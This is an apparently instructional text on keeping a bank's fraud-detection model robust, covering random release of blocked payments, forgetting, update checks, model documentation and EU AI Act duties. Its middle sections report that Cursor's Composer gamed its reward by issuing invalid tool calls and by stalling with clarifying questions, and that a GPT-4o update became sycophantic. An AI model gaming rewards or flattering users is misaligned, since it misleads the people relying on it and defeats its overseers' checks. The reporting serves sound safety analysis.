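Gaps in the data on particular payment patterns do more damage than the low overall fraud rate. Suppose 100 payments a day are for late-night orders to a new address, and 20 of them are fraudulent. The model blocks 90, including nearly all the frauds, and approves the ten that look safest, which contain one fraud every five days. The approved payments have a fraud rate of 2 per cent. A model retrained on them could easily estimate the fraud risk for the whole pattern as below the bank's 5 per cent threshold and approve all such payments.

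Almost 20 extra frauds a day would then get through. If chargebacks take 45 days to arrive, the bank would lose about €107,000 before it had the evidence to block the pattern again. Once the bank blocked it, the frauds would disappear from the labelled data, and a later retraining could repeat the mistake.

The bank could instead label every blocked payment as fraud, which *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes as common practice. Each day's data would then contain 1,198 payments labelled fraudulent, including 998 honest ones. Retraining would teach the model to keep blocking the same kinds of honest customer, because the labels produced by its earlier decisions would seem to confirm them. The paper argues that developers need to deal with these labels before they can make such a system fair.

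### Releasing a random sample

The bank can recover the missing evidence by approving some payments that it would normally block. Suppose it chooses 1 per cent of flagged payments at random, about 12 a day, approves them, and waits for any disputes. Each released payment represents 100 flagged ones, so the engineers give it a weight of 100 in training. On average, the daily totals become

payments: 98,842 + 100 × 11.58 = 100,000

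frauds: 40 + 100 × 1.6 = 200

which restores the true rate of 0.2 per cent. In the late-night pattern, the bank would release about 27 payments a month, of which about six would be fraudulent. This gives an estimated fraud rate of 22 per cent, with a margin of about 16 points either way, so a month of releases is only just enough to show that the rate exceeds the 5 per cent threshold.

The releases let through about 1.6 extra frauds a day, which cost €192 a day, or €70,000 a year. In return, about ten honest customers a day get their payments approved. The bank should refund anyone who loses money, and it may want to exclude very large payments. But the model would then still have no evidence about those payments, because weighting can't make up for payments that have no chance of release. The bank should also make one random choice per card, not one per attempt, or a gang could keep retrying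 a payment until it went through.

The same sample is useful for testing. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains that the payment company Stripe adds randomness to its live system so that it can evaluate its current models correctly as well as train new ones. If the bank released none of its blocked payments, it could not reliably tell that about six in seven of them were honest.

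Giving every flagged payment the same chance of release is simple but not the most efficient approach. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* suggests favouring payments that would cost little if fraudulent or for which the model's prediction is uncertain. For example, the bank could release 2 per cent of flagged payments under €100, each with a weight of 50, and 0.5 per cent of larger ones, each with a weight of 200.

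Insurers face a related problem, because they usually learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. Simulations in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) suggest that if an insurer always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud, its model may never learn the true pattern, however many claims it investigates. The model did appear to learn the pattern when claims were chosen at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, so that a claim at 20 per cent was ten times as likely to be investigated as one at 2 per cent. The general conditions under which this works remain a conjecture.

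Revelas and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, which the e-commerce paper suggested for fraud. This method draws a plausible fraud rate for each group of claims from what the insurer knows so far, then investigates the group with the highest draw. In their simulations, it could be slow to learn about groups with little fraud. Since most of the bank's payments are honest, a simple random release is probably a safer start.

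#### Learning from blocked payments without releasing any

Qu and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of letting fraudulent payments through. They trained a model on 2.06 million approved payments from February 2026 and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. For approved payments, the model's reward depended on what happened. For blocked ones, it earned a reward for blocking payments that eBay's newest fraud models scored above a certain threshold and approving those below it. A language model wrote the reward as computer code. It could use 14 kinds of evidence but relied on only two, the fraud models' score and the type of buyer.

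The team compared the results on payments from April to July 2026, with each model set to catch 80 per cent of fraud by value. Of the money the new model blocked, 55 per cent was fraudulent, compared with about 50 per cent for a model trained only on approved payments and 47 per cent for eBay's production model. The advantage was less consistent when the models had to catch 90 per cent of fraud. The new model was still ahead over the four months combined, but the model trained on approved payments did better in three of them.

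Blocked payments in the test months had no labels either, so these results don't measure how well the new model judges them. The score used in the reward is only another model's guess. Qu and colleagues warn that if the old system blocked payments because of information the newest models don't have, the new model can inherit its bias. The bank could use this method to learn from its many blocked payments, but it would still need to release a few at random to check the guesses.

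### Forgetting earlier skills

A model that continues training on new data alone can lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training reduces the loss on the new data, and that loss doesn't measure performance on older cases. Suppose the bank's model has learned to catch winter gift-card fraud partly by weighting night-time purchases heavily. In summer, honest holidaymakers shop late, so further training lowers that weight. When the gift-card gang returns in December, the model misses frauds it would have caught a year earlier.

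AESIA recommends tracking forgetting with measures such as backward transfer. This is the average, over all earlier periods, of

score on that period now − score on that period just after training on it

Suppose the model caught 80 per cent of winter frauds after its winter training and 82 per cent of spring frauds after its spring training. After summer training, it catches 60 per cent of the same winter frauds and 78 per cent of the same spring frauds. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, −20 and −4 points, which is −12 points. The average doesn't show that detection fell much more for winter frauds, so the bank should also look at each period separately.

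One of the remedies that AESIA lists is replay, in which engineers mix stored examples from earlier periods into each new batch. Another, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the parameters that mattered most for earlier cases. It minimises

L_new(θ) + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly earlier performance depends on that parameter. A large λ (lambda) protects old skills but slows new learning. Elastic weight consolidation is useful when the developer can't keep old data, such as for privacy reasons. The bank keeps its payment records, so replay or retraining from scratch on several years of data is simpler. Either way, the bank needs the released payments, because frauds that the model blocks never enter the labelled records.

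### Rewards that miss the real aim

A system that learns from user reactions needs a number to maximise, and that number is only a substitute for what the developer wants. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described two products that it trains this way. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. If Cursor wants to show only suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of being accepted, it can give 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

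0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p exceeds 25 per cent. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated.

The model must behave somewhat randomly, because users can't react to suggestions it never shows, just as a blocked payment gets no label. Cursor also needs new data after every update, because the calculation that improves the model is valid only for reactions to the current version. The company therefore released a new version and collected data on it every 1.5 to 2 hours, from a service that handled over 400 million requests a day.

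The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions, which the reward encouraged.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up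 messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error.

Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. For example, if a success earned 1 point and a failure −1, a task with a 30 per cent chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call would avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

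The second problem was harder to notice because it looked like good behaviour. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

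Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is riskier in live training but also harder to hide, because real users object when a model fails to help them. User complaints can expose broken tool calls, which users can see, but not cases where a model gets a better reward by doing something users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

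OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback, without enough attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the changes to training and explained why the company's checks had failed.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

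Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

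OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the evidence that the ratings caused the problem is suggestive but incomplete.

Before its release, the update had generally done well in automated tests, and a small group of users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

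The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. If people rate flattery highly, both the training reward and the trial will favour a flattering model. Adding more users would have made the trial's estimate more precise but would not have solved this problem.

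OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

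Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and hands-on testing. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Because it had not proactively announced this update, it committed to announcing even small ones and explaining their known limitations.

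The promise to let testers' doubts block a release is probably the most important, since it would have applied directly to this case. But testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change, and a company that stops for every doubt will release very little. A reasonable compromise is to respond to such a doubt by designing a test. For example, testers could give the model a series of bad plans and count how often it praised them.

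### Agents that change through memory

A language model's behavior can change from week to week even if its parameters stay fixed. Many agents (systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) save notes about earlier work and later add relevant ones to the model's input. OpenAI reported that user memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. This evidence is limited, but the way memory works gives some reason for concern.

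Suppose the bank's assistant handles a disputed hotel bill and wrongly saves the note "This hotel group always refunds, so no check is needed." If the assistant retrieves the note in 30 similar disputes a day, one mistake affects 210 cases in a week. It may also save each of those cases as another example of a dispute that needed no check, which would create a feedback loop without any training.

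Restoring an earlier version of the model would not help, because the note would still be there. The bank needs to store the source and date of every note, let staff delete notes, and keep dated copies of the whole memory. It should also test the assistant with realistic memories, since a test that starts with an empty memory would not reveal the fault. A stricter option is to save customers' preferences automatically but require a person to approve any note that changes how the assistant handles disputes. The assistant would learn more slowly, but there are far fewer of these notes than there are disputes.

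### A procedure for updates

The bank can reduce all these risks by putting several checks between new data and a new model.

#### Quarantine the new data

New data should not go straight into training. The wait for disputes also gives the bank time to look for poisoned records. In AESIA's false-report example, police officers record the correct answer whenever the system makes a mistake. The system saves an anonymised copy for a future update instead of learning from it immediately.

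However, a dataset made only of corrections would contain just the errors that officers noticed. The developer should also include a random sample of the cases that seemed correct, checked in the same way. Otherwise the updated model may improve on the corrected cases and get worse on the rest.

#### Use the reference test set

A reference test set is a fixed, protected set of cases on which the bank tests every version of the model. It should include randomly released payments and frauds from each season, so that the bank can detect both forgetting and wrongful blocks. The bank also needs a second set of more recent cases, because old cases cannot show how well a model handles current fraud.

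Testing both versions on the same cases makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old model catches 1,600 of 2,000 frauds and the new one catches 1,630. If each model was tested on a different set of frauds, a gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same set, the bank can ignore the frauds that both models caught or both missed. If the new model caught 90 that the old one missed and missed 60 that the old one caught, the net gain is 30. The standard error of that gain is about √(90 + 60), or 12, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

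The engineers should still examine the 60 frauds that the new model no longer catches. If 40 of them are winter gift-card purchases, the model has become worse at detecting that kind of fraud, and the bank will lose money to it in December.

Each version should also be compared with a fixed baseline, not just its predecessor. If each weekly update lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, no single test will probably detect the drop, but the model will lose about 10 points in a year.

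#### Run both versions side by side

The bank can then run the new model alongside the old one, as it would after drift. It will eventually learn from the labels which version was right about payments the old model approves, but for payments the old model blocks, it again has to rely on releasing some at random.

Suppose the new model would approve 300 of the 1,158 payments that the old one blocks each day. The bank would release about three of these a day, or 90 in a month. If only two of the 90 turned out to be fraudulent, the new model would probably be right to approve most such payments.

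#### Release in stages and keep a way back

AESIA suggests a canary deployment, in which a small segment of users gets the new version first. The size of this group limits what the bank can learn. With 1 per cent of traffic, the new model would process only two frauds a day, so even a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent would be hard to detect within a week. With 10 per cent, it would process about 140 frauds in a week and miss 56 instead of 28, a difference that would be clear once the labels arrived. The bank could detect a rise in wrongful blocks from 1 to 3 per cent much sooner, because even 1 per cent of traffic includes almost 1,000 legitimate payments a day.

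To switch back to an old model, the bank must have kept it together with its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. The bank should practise the switch, because restoring a large service can take a day. It should also record which version handled each payment. If a faulty version runs for a month, its decisions affect that month's data, and the engineers may need to exclude some of it from the next training run.

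### The FDA's change control plans

US regulators have made a similar procedure part of the approval of medical devices. A manufacturer that changes an approved device may need to apply again, which would make frequent updates to an AI system impractical. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get planned changes approved in advance. The plan has three parts:

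- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the plan can cover automatic or manual updates, and changes to every device or only to some. A manufacturer that departs from the plan needs to submit a new application.

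A similar plan for the bank might allow quarterly retraining on card payments and a blocking threshold between 3 and 7 per cent. It would list the tests that each version must pass and the results that would require the bank to restore the old version. Scoring instant transfers or using a new source of customer data would fall outside the plan and require a full review.

Writing the plan in advance makes it harder for a team to justify weak results after seeing them. But the regulator approves a method for producing new versions, not each version, so the plan protects patients only if its tests measure the right things. OpenAI's update did well in most of its checks because none of them measured sycophancy. A plan should also let people who use the system stop an update for a reason nobody predicted.

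### Freezing a model or letting it learn

A frozen model is easier to control than one that keeps learning. Its test results still describe the model in use, nobody can corrupt it through new training data, and it cannot forget what it has learned. But it can become outdated as the world changes. How often to update it depends partly on cost.

Suppose each update costs K, including all the checks, and the daily loss from an ageing model grows by a each day. If the bank updates every T days, its average daily cost is

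K/T + aT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/a). If the catch rate falls by one percentage point a month, the bank misses two more frauds a day after 30 days, at a cost of €240, so a is €8. With K at €20,000, the best interval is about 71 days, at an average cost of roughly €570 a day. Weekly updates would cost about €2,900 a day and yearly ones about €1,500.

The risk of a bad update raises K. If one update in ten caused a loss of €100,000, K would rise to €30,000 and the best interval to about 87 days. Automated tests would lower K, but more frequent updates would gain the bank little as long as labels took weeks to arrive. The calculation also assumes that the model ages steadily, so a sudden change in fraud would justify an earlier update.

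Cursor's users usually react within an hour, the company has an enormous amount of data, and a programmer can often undo a bad edit. Rapid learning is much harder to justify for a system whose mistakes cannot be undone or are discovered only months later, as in many medical uses.

The bank can treat parts of its system differently. It could retrain the fraud model every quarter, with random releases throughout the year. Staff could adjust spending limits and the blocking threshold the same day, within a range that the engineers have already tested. That would let the bank respond quickly to a new kind of fraud without using an untested model.

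## What to record about data, models and systems

Engineers rely on earlier records when they switch back to an old model, remove a month of bad labels or judge whether an alarm matters. The bank needs records of its training data, each model version and the system around the model. A good test of a record is whether an engineer who never met the builders could use it.

A record of the data should let that engineer rebuild the training set and repair it. Suppose the builders left out the latest 45 days but recorded the set only as "last year's payments". The engineer following this description will include those days, along with 1,800 missed frauds that customers have not yet disputed, and the rebuilt set will look complete.

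A model's record should give readers enough information to judge the model and repeat its tests. It should state which cases a test left out, because a catch rate of 85 per cent is not clearly better than the bank's 80 per cent if the test excluded new accounts, where the model catches only 35 per cent. To repeat the test, readers also need the same cases, blocking threshold and input-preparation software. Without these, they cannot tell whether a lower result comes from a worse model or a different test.

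A record of the system should tell staff how to run, repair and stop the system, which even a complete description of the model would not cover. If the scores go wrong at night, the person on duty has to know which program supplies the amounts, how to restore the previous version, who may switch the model off, and what then happens to the payments.

### Datasheets

A datasheet is a structured record of how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it should not be used for. Gebru and colleagues published the best-known template in 2021. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) lists the template's seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

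Several questions under these headings matter for robustness. One is whether the dataset depends on outside links, which an attacker may be able to take over by buying an expired domain. Another is whether others can add data, and whether anyone checks what they add.

The template also has a question about whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set. The bank's full answer is that the dataset contains all approved payments and a random 1 per cent of flagged ones, each with a weight of 100. If the datasheet omitted the weight, a later engineer would train on data in which fraud looked almost five times rarer than it is.

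The template suits a finished, published dataset, but the bank's data keeps changing as customers dispute payments. The bank should therefore write a dated datasheet for every training set and store each label change with its date. An engineer can then reconstruct the labels as they stood on the day of training.

### Model cards

A model card is a short structured record of a model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

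The "factors" are conditions or groups for which performance may differ, and the quantitative analyses give results for each factor and for combinations of them. This makes it easier to spot a poor result that a good overall score would conceal, as it did for the bank's new accounts. But the more factors are combined, the fewer cases each group contains. If the engineers split 400 test frauds by two ages of account, five types of merchant and three ranges of amount, they get 30 groups of about 13 frauds. A catch rate of 80 per cent in such a group has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so a model card should give the number of cases beside every rate.

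The format's main gap for robustness is that, although a card gives the model's version and date, it has no section for later test results or for events that would make the original results out of date. The bank can add both. For example, it can write in the card that engineers must repeat the tests if the bank starts accepting payments from a new country.

### Records of the whole system

Arnold and colleagues proposed FactSheets in 2018 to describe an AI service as its supplier delivers it, although Appel groups FactSheets with model cards as documentation of models. Appel also notes that organisations use models and datasets inside larger systems, and suggests that researchers explore combining model and dataset records in one document to save effort.

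A short system record with links to the current datasheet and model card is easier to keep correct than a single document, though a single document would be easier to find. The parts go out of date at different speeds. The fraud model changes every quarter, while the bank may adjust a spending limit on any day. AESIA (2025) describes a similar arrangement in its separate guide to technical documentation, where the provider of an example employee promotion system keeps a master document that shows where to find everything else.

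The most detailed list of system-level contents comes from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the list, which includes:

- how the system interacts with other hardware and software
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements
- test methods, and test reports with dates and signatures
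- foreseeable unintended outcomes
- relevant changes over the system's life
- the plan for monitoring it after release

A bank could use this list as a template whether or not the law applies to its model, but it would have to add a few items. Annex IV covers cybersecurity measures but does not explicitly mention the attacker the provider chose them to guard against. It also has no entry for past incidents or for options the provider tried and rejected.

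### Adding security to the templates

Neither datasheets nor model cards have a section on security. Appel links this to a general lack of awareness, citing an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues. Almost two thirds of the practitioners interviewed rated security as important or very important, yet 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common types of attack the researchers mentioned.

Appel proposes a tenth section for model cards. It would cover how attractive the model is to attackers and how many people have access to it, where its data came from, what the developers did to protect it, how many queries a user may make, and the results of any security tests. Datasheets would gain four questions:

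- Does the dataset's purpose make an attack more likely?
- Did anyone take measures against attacks while processing the data?
- Which attacks on the dataset have succeeded before?
- Will there be security updates?

The question about earlier attacks is probably the most useful of the four, because a buyer could hardly find the answer alone. The question about protective measures is weaker because it can be answered with a bare "yes". The bank would learn more from a record of who can add labels and how many each account can contribute. It would also need to know the conditions of a security test to make much sense of the result.

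Appel acknowledges that security details in a public document could help attackers. Writers may also lack the information they need, and so leave gaps or write something false. And a better template doesn't help if a team writes no documentation.

The bank can reduce the risk to its security by keeping two versions of the documentation. AESIA's provider does this, with a public area for users and controlled access for official assessors. The bank could tell merchants which data format the model needs, but keep the threat model and the blocking threshold to itself. Secrecy makes an attack take a gang more effort, though it is a weak defence by itself.

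### Contents that matter for robustness

Every other claim in the record holds only within the stated operating domain and threat model, so both should contain facts that staff can check. If the threat model describes a gang with 500 stolen cards a month and investigators find one with 5,000, staff can see that the attack tests need repeating. If it only mentions "sophisticated attackers", they can't tell when the description is out of date.

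The record of test results should include the pass marks and the reasons for them. AESIA advises providers to document their robustness metrics and thresholds, and how to interpret the metrics. The bank's requirement to catch 75 per cent of frauds came from a limit of €6,000 on daily losses and an average loss of €120 per missed fraud. If the average rises to €200, the same limit allows only 30 missed frauds a day out of 200, and the requirement becomes 85 per cent. The current model would fail that requirement, but an engineer who knew only the 75 per cent figure would have no reason to change it.

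The record should state how long labels usually take to arrive from each source and what format each dependency uses, including the currency and unit of every amount. For each alarm, it should give the normal level, the level that triggers it and the action that follows. It should also list each known failure next to whatever the bank does to compensate for it. Otherwise, someone might remove a spending limit on new accounts without knowing that the model misses most of the fraud on those accounts.

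Engineers most often leave out the history of their decisions, perhaps because it seems obvious at the time. Recording rejected options can keep a successor from trying a bad idea again. Recording why a safeguard exists can stop someone from removing it. The random release of flagged payments looks like a fault that lets fraud through unless the engineer knows its purpose. Recording when a safeguard would no longer be necessary also helps. For example, the bank could drop its limit on customer confirmations if it stopped using them as labels.

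A system that uses a language model needs further records. Jiang and colleagues recommend logging prompt injections, monitoring how often attacks succeed, and having procedures for escalating incidents and managing software fixes. For the bank's email summariser, the logs should include the original emails so that engineers can run the same attacks against the next version.

### A filled-in record for the fraud model

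A compact version of the bank's record might look like this. The last column shows where each entry comes from.

| Entry | Content on 1 September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 14 with input software 3.2; blocks payments with a fraud score above 5%; replaced model 13 on 1 July | Software |
| Operating domain | Card payments of €1 to €10,000 from 30 listed countries; not for transfers or loan decisions | Fraud manager |
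| Threat model | A gang with 500 stolen cards a month; chooses amount, hour and merchant; sees only whether a payment goes through | Security team |
| Training data | Payments at least 45 days old, plus a random 1% of flagged payments with a weight of 100 | Software |
| Label sources | Disputes, analysts, and at most five confirmations per account for similar purchases | Engineer |
| Test results | 320 of 400 frauds caught (80%, ±4 points); 1% of legitimate payments blocked | Software |
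| Pass marks | At least 75% of frauds caught, from a loss limit of €6,000 a day; at most 1.5% of legitimate payments blocked, from a limit of 1,500 complaints a day | Fraud manager |
| Known failures | Catches only 14 of 40 frauds on new accounts, so a spending limit applies to them | Engineer |
| Alarms | A merchant group's median amount changes tenfold: ask for the data again. More than 115 missed frauds in a week reported within a day of payment (usually 84): check for new tactics | Engineer |
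| Dependencies | Payment feed (cents, with currency and unit stated), dispute records, banking app | Software and engineer |
| Past incidents | March: merchants sent euros instead of cents. May: 12 accounts added 300 false labels | Incident team |
| Rejected options | Multiplying suspicious amounts by 100, because some customers really do spend €4.50 | Engineer |
| Reasons for safeguards | Random release: blocked payments otherwise have no labels. Limit on confirmations: stops a few accounts from changing what the model learns | Engineer |
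| Stopping | The duty manager can restore model 13 with its own threshold; a simple backup rule runs if scoring fails | Operations manager |

The record should include the normal level of missed frauds, because the alarm limit is calculated from it. About 12 missed frauds a day are normally discovered within a day of payment, or 84 a week, and chance typically moves the weekly total by about nine either way. The limit of 115 is more than three times that distance above normal, but well below the 168 or so expected if missed fraud doubled. If the normal level changes, an engineer can work out a new limit in the same way.

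### What software can fill in

Software can copy version numbers, settings, file hashes, test results and lists of connected programs directly from the live system. This saves time and keeps many entries current. If a record has 40 entries and each has a 2 per cent chance per month of becoming wrong, about nine will be wrong after a year without updates. If software updates 25 of them automatically, only about three of the other 15 will be wrong.

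However, copying a setting does not record the reason for it. Software can detect that one group of merchants has a stricter threshold, but perhaps only an engineer remembers why. People also have to decide which misuse to expect, which attackers to prepare for and how much loss the bank will accept. Even the list of dependencies needs some human input, because a program that receives the number 450 cannot always determine whether the amount is in cents or euros.

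Appel reports that fully automatic methods often introduce errors and biases, and she prefers interactive tools that help the author examine the model while writing. She still considers poor automatic documentation better than none. That is reasonable for a list of settings, but less so for the reasons behind a safeguard. A language model could read the code and write a plausible but wrong reason, and a successor might act on it. If the entry were blank, the successor would at least know to ask somebody. The bank should let software draft only the factual entries, and have a named person write or approve the rest.

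### How complete the records are

Developers have often left out the parts of model cards that matter most for robustness. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang et al., 2024), cited by Appel, found that fewer than half of the models studied had a card. Developers most often completed the sections on training and citation. They filled in the section on risks, limitations and biases on fewer than 20 per cent of the cards, and the same was true of environmental impact.

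These figures describe past practice in places that encouraged model cards, so they are a poor guide to what companies do now or would do under a legal duty. The pattern is still informative because a developer can copy training details and a citation from existing files, but has to investigate a model to describe its limits.

Documentation for ordinary software has similar problems. Appel also cites a 2020 survey of 146 practitioners by Aghajani and colleagues, which found that documentation commonly contained errors and gaps, mainly for lack of time. A longer template could make these problems worse, which is one argument for letting software fill in whatever it can.

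### The AI Act's documentation duties

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep records of this kind. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a provider must write the technical documentation before releasing the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must contain at least the items in Annex IV. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission has to create.

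Like those of Article 15, these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set those dates, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems that public authorities will use, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

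A company could therefore run an old system for years without this documentation, then need all of it for one redesign. By then, the people who knew why the system worked as it did might have left, so it is easier to record the reasons while they can still explain them.

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after they release the system. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep it with the records that financial-services law already requires. The article does not mention later versions, so a provider that updates a system regularly would be wise to count the ten years from the last version.

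In AESIA's example, the provider keeps digital files available for ten years by making backup copies and depositing the access details with a notary for the whole period. The provider should also test those details every year, because they would stop working if someone changed the password or closed the account.

Logs, the automatic records of a system's operation, have a shorter minimum retention period. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of logs would not be enough for the bank to compare one December with the previous one. If data-protection law prevented it from keeping records of individual payments for longer, it could keep anonymous daily totals.

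The 2026 regulation also covers companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes, and give them enough documentation to assess compliance. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly forbidden changing its system into a high-risk one. A bank that buys a model should therefore ask for a list of known failures before it signs the contract.

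The bank's own fraud model probably falls outside these duties, as it does outside Article 15, unless the lending team starts using its scores.

### The quality-management standard

Article 17 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for building the AI system consistently and correcting faults. EN 18286:2026 is the European standard for meeting this requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the standard's approval to June 2026 and lists risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity among the subjects it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July.

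According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. From then on, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, and does not replace the evidence of robustness that Article 15 requires. A company could have excellent procedures for approving test reports and still release a model that misses most fraud on new accounts. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is hard to accept while the separate standard on robustness remains unfinished.

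Good procedures help keep records up to date. AESIA recommends a written procedure for tracking changes and a clear chain of responsibility for recording them. At the bank, this could mean that nobody can change the blocking threshold without entering the new value, the reason and the test results. The amended Article 17 requires procedures in proportion to a company's size, so smaller providers may use simpler ones as long as they still give the protection that the Act demands.

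### Whether documentation changes practice

One objection to keeping these records is that it produces paperwork instead of robustness. A team with a deadline can write "no significant risks", and an inspector who checks only that every section is filled in will accept it. The record may do harm if managers take a completed one as proof that somebody has tested the system. The model cards that Liang and colleagues studied are consistent with part of this objection, since developers mostly filled in the sections that took little thought.

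There is little direct evidence on whether security documentation makes systems harder to attack. Appel has not tested the proposed security sections, but suggests an experiment in which companies require some of their staff to use them. Researchers would then attack systems with and without the new documentation and compare the success rates.

Such an experiment would need many systems. Suppose the attack succeeds against 60 per cent of systems without the documentation and 40 per cent of those with it. Researchers would need about 97 systems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference. Repeating the attack on the same few systems would not help much, because the results would still depend on how the teams behind them happened to work. Appel also suggests comparing how much security information the two kinds of documentation contain. That would be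 much easier, but it would not measure how well the systems resist attack.

A record that lists every known risk beside its test can make a missing test easier to notice. Before its GPT-4o update, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. Such a record would have shown the gap, and somebody might have asked about it. That might not have changed the outcome, because the company also released the update despite its testers' doubts.

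The bank can make careless entries less likely by using the record in its daily work. If the scoring software reads the blocking threshold from the record, the entry cannot differ from the live setting. The bank can also use software to prevent the release of any model without a dated test report, though this check cannot establish whether the tests were any good.

Every few months, someone from another team can compare a random sample of the remaining entries with the live system. If nine of the 40 entries are wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The checker should also ask the engineers to explain one safeguard and one rejected option, since an entry that nobody can explain is unlikely to help whoever next has to repair the system.

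## Keeping a system robust when its staff change

When an engineer leaves the bank, the fraud model's parameters, code and threshold stay the same, so it scores payments as before and a test would give the same result. But the system is less robust, because the remaining staff may respond more slowly when conditions change, or may damage the system while trying to improve it.

### What leaves with an engineer

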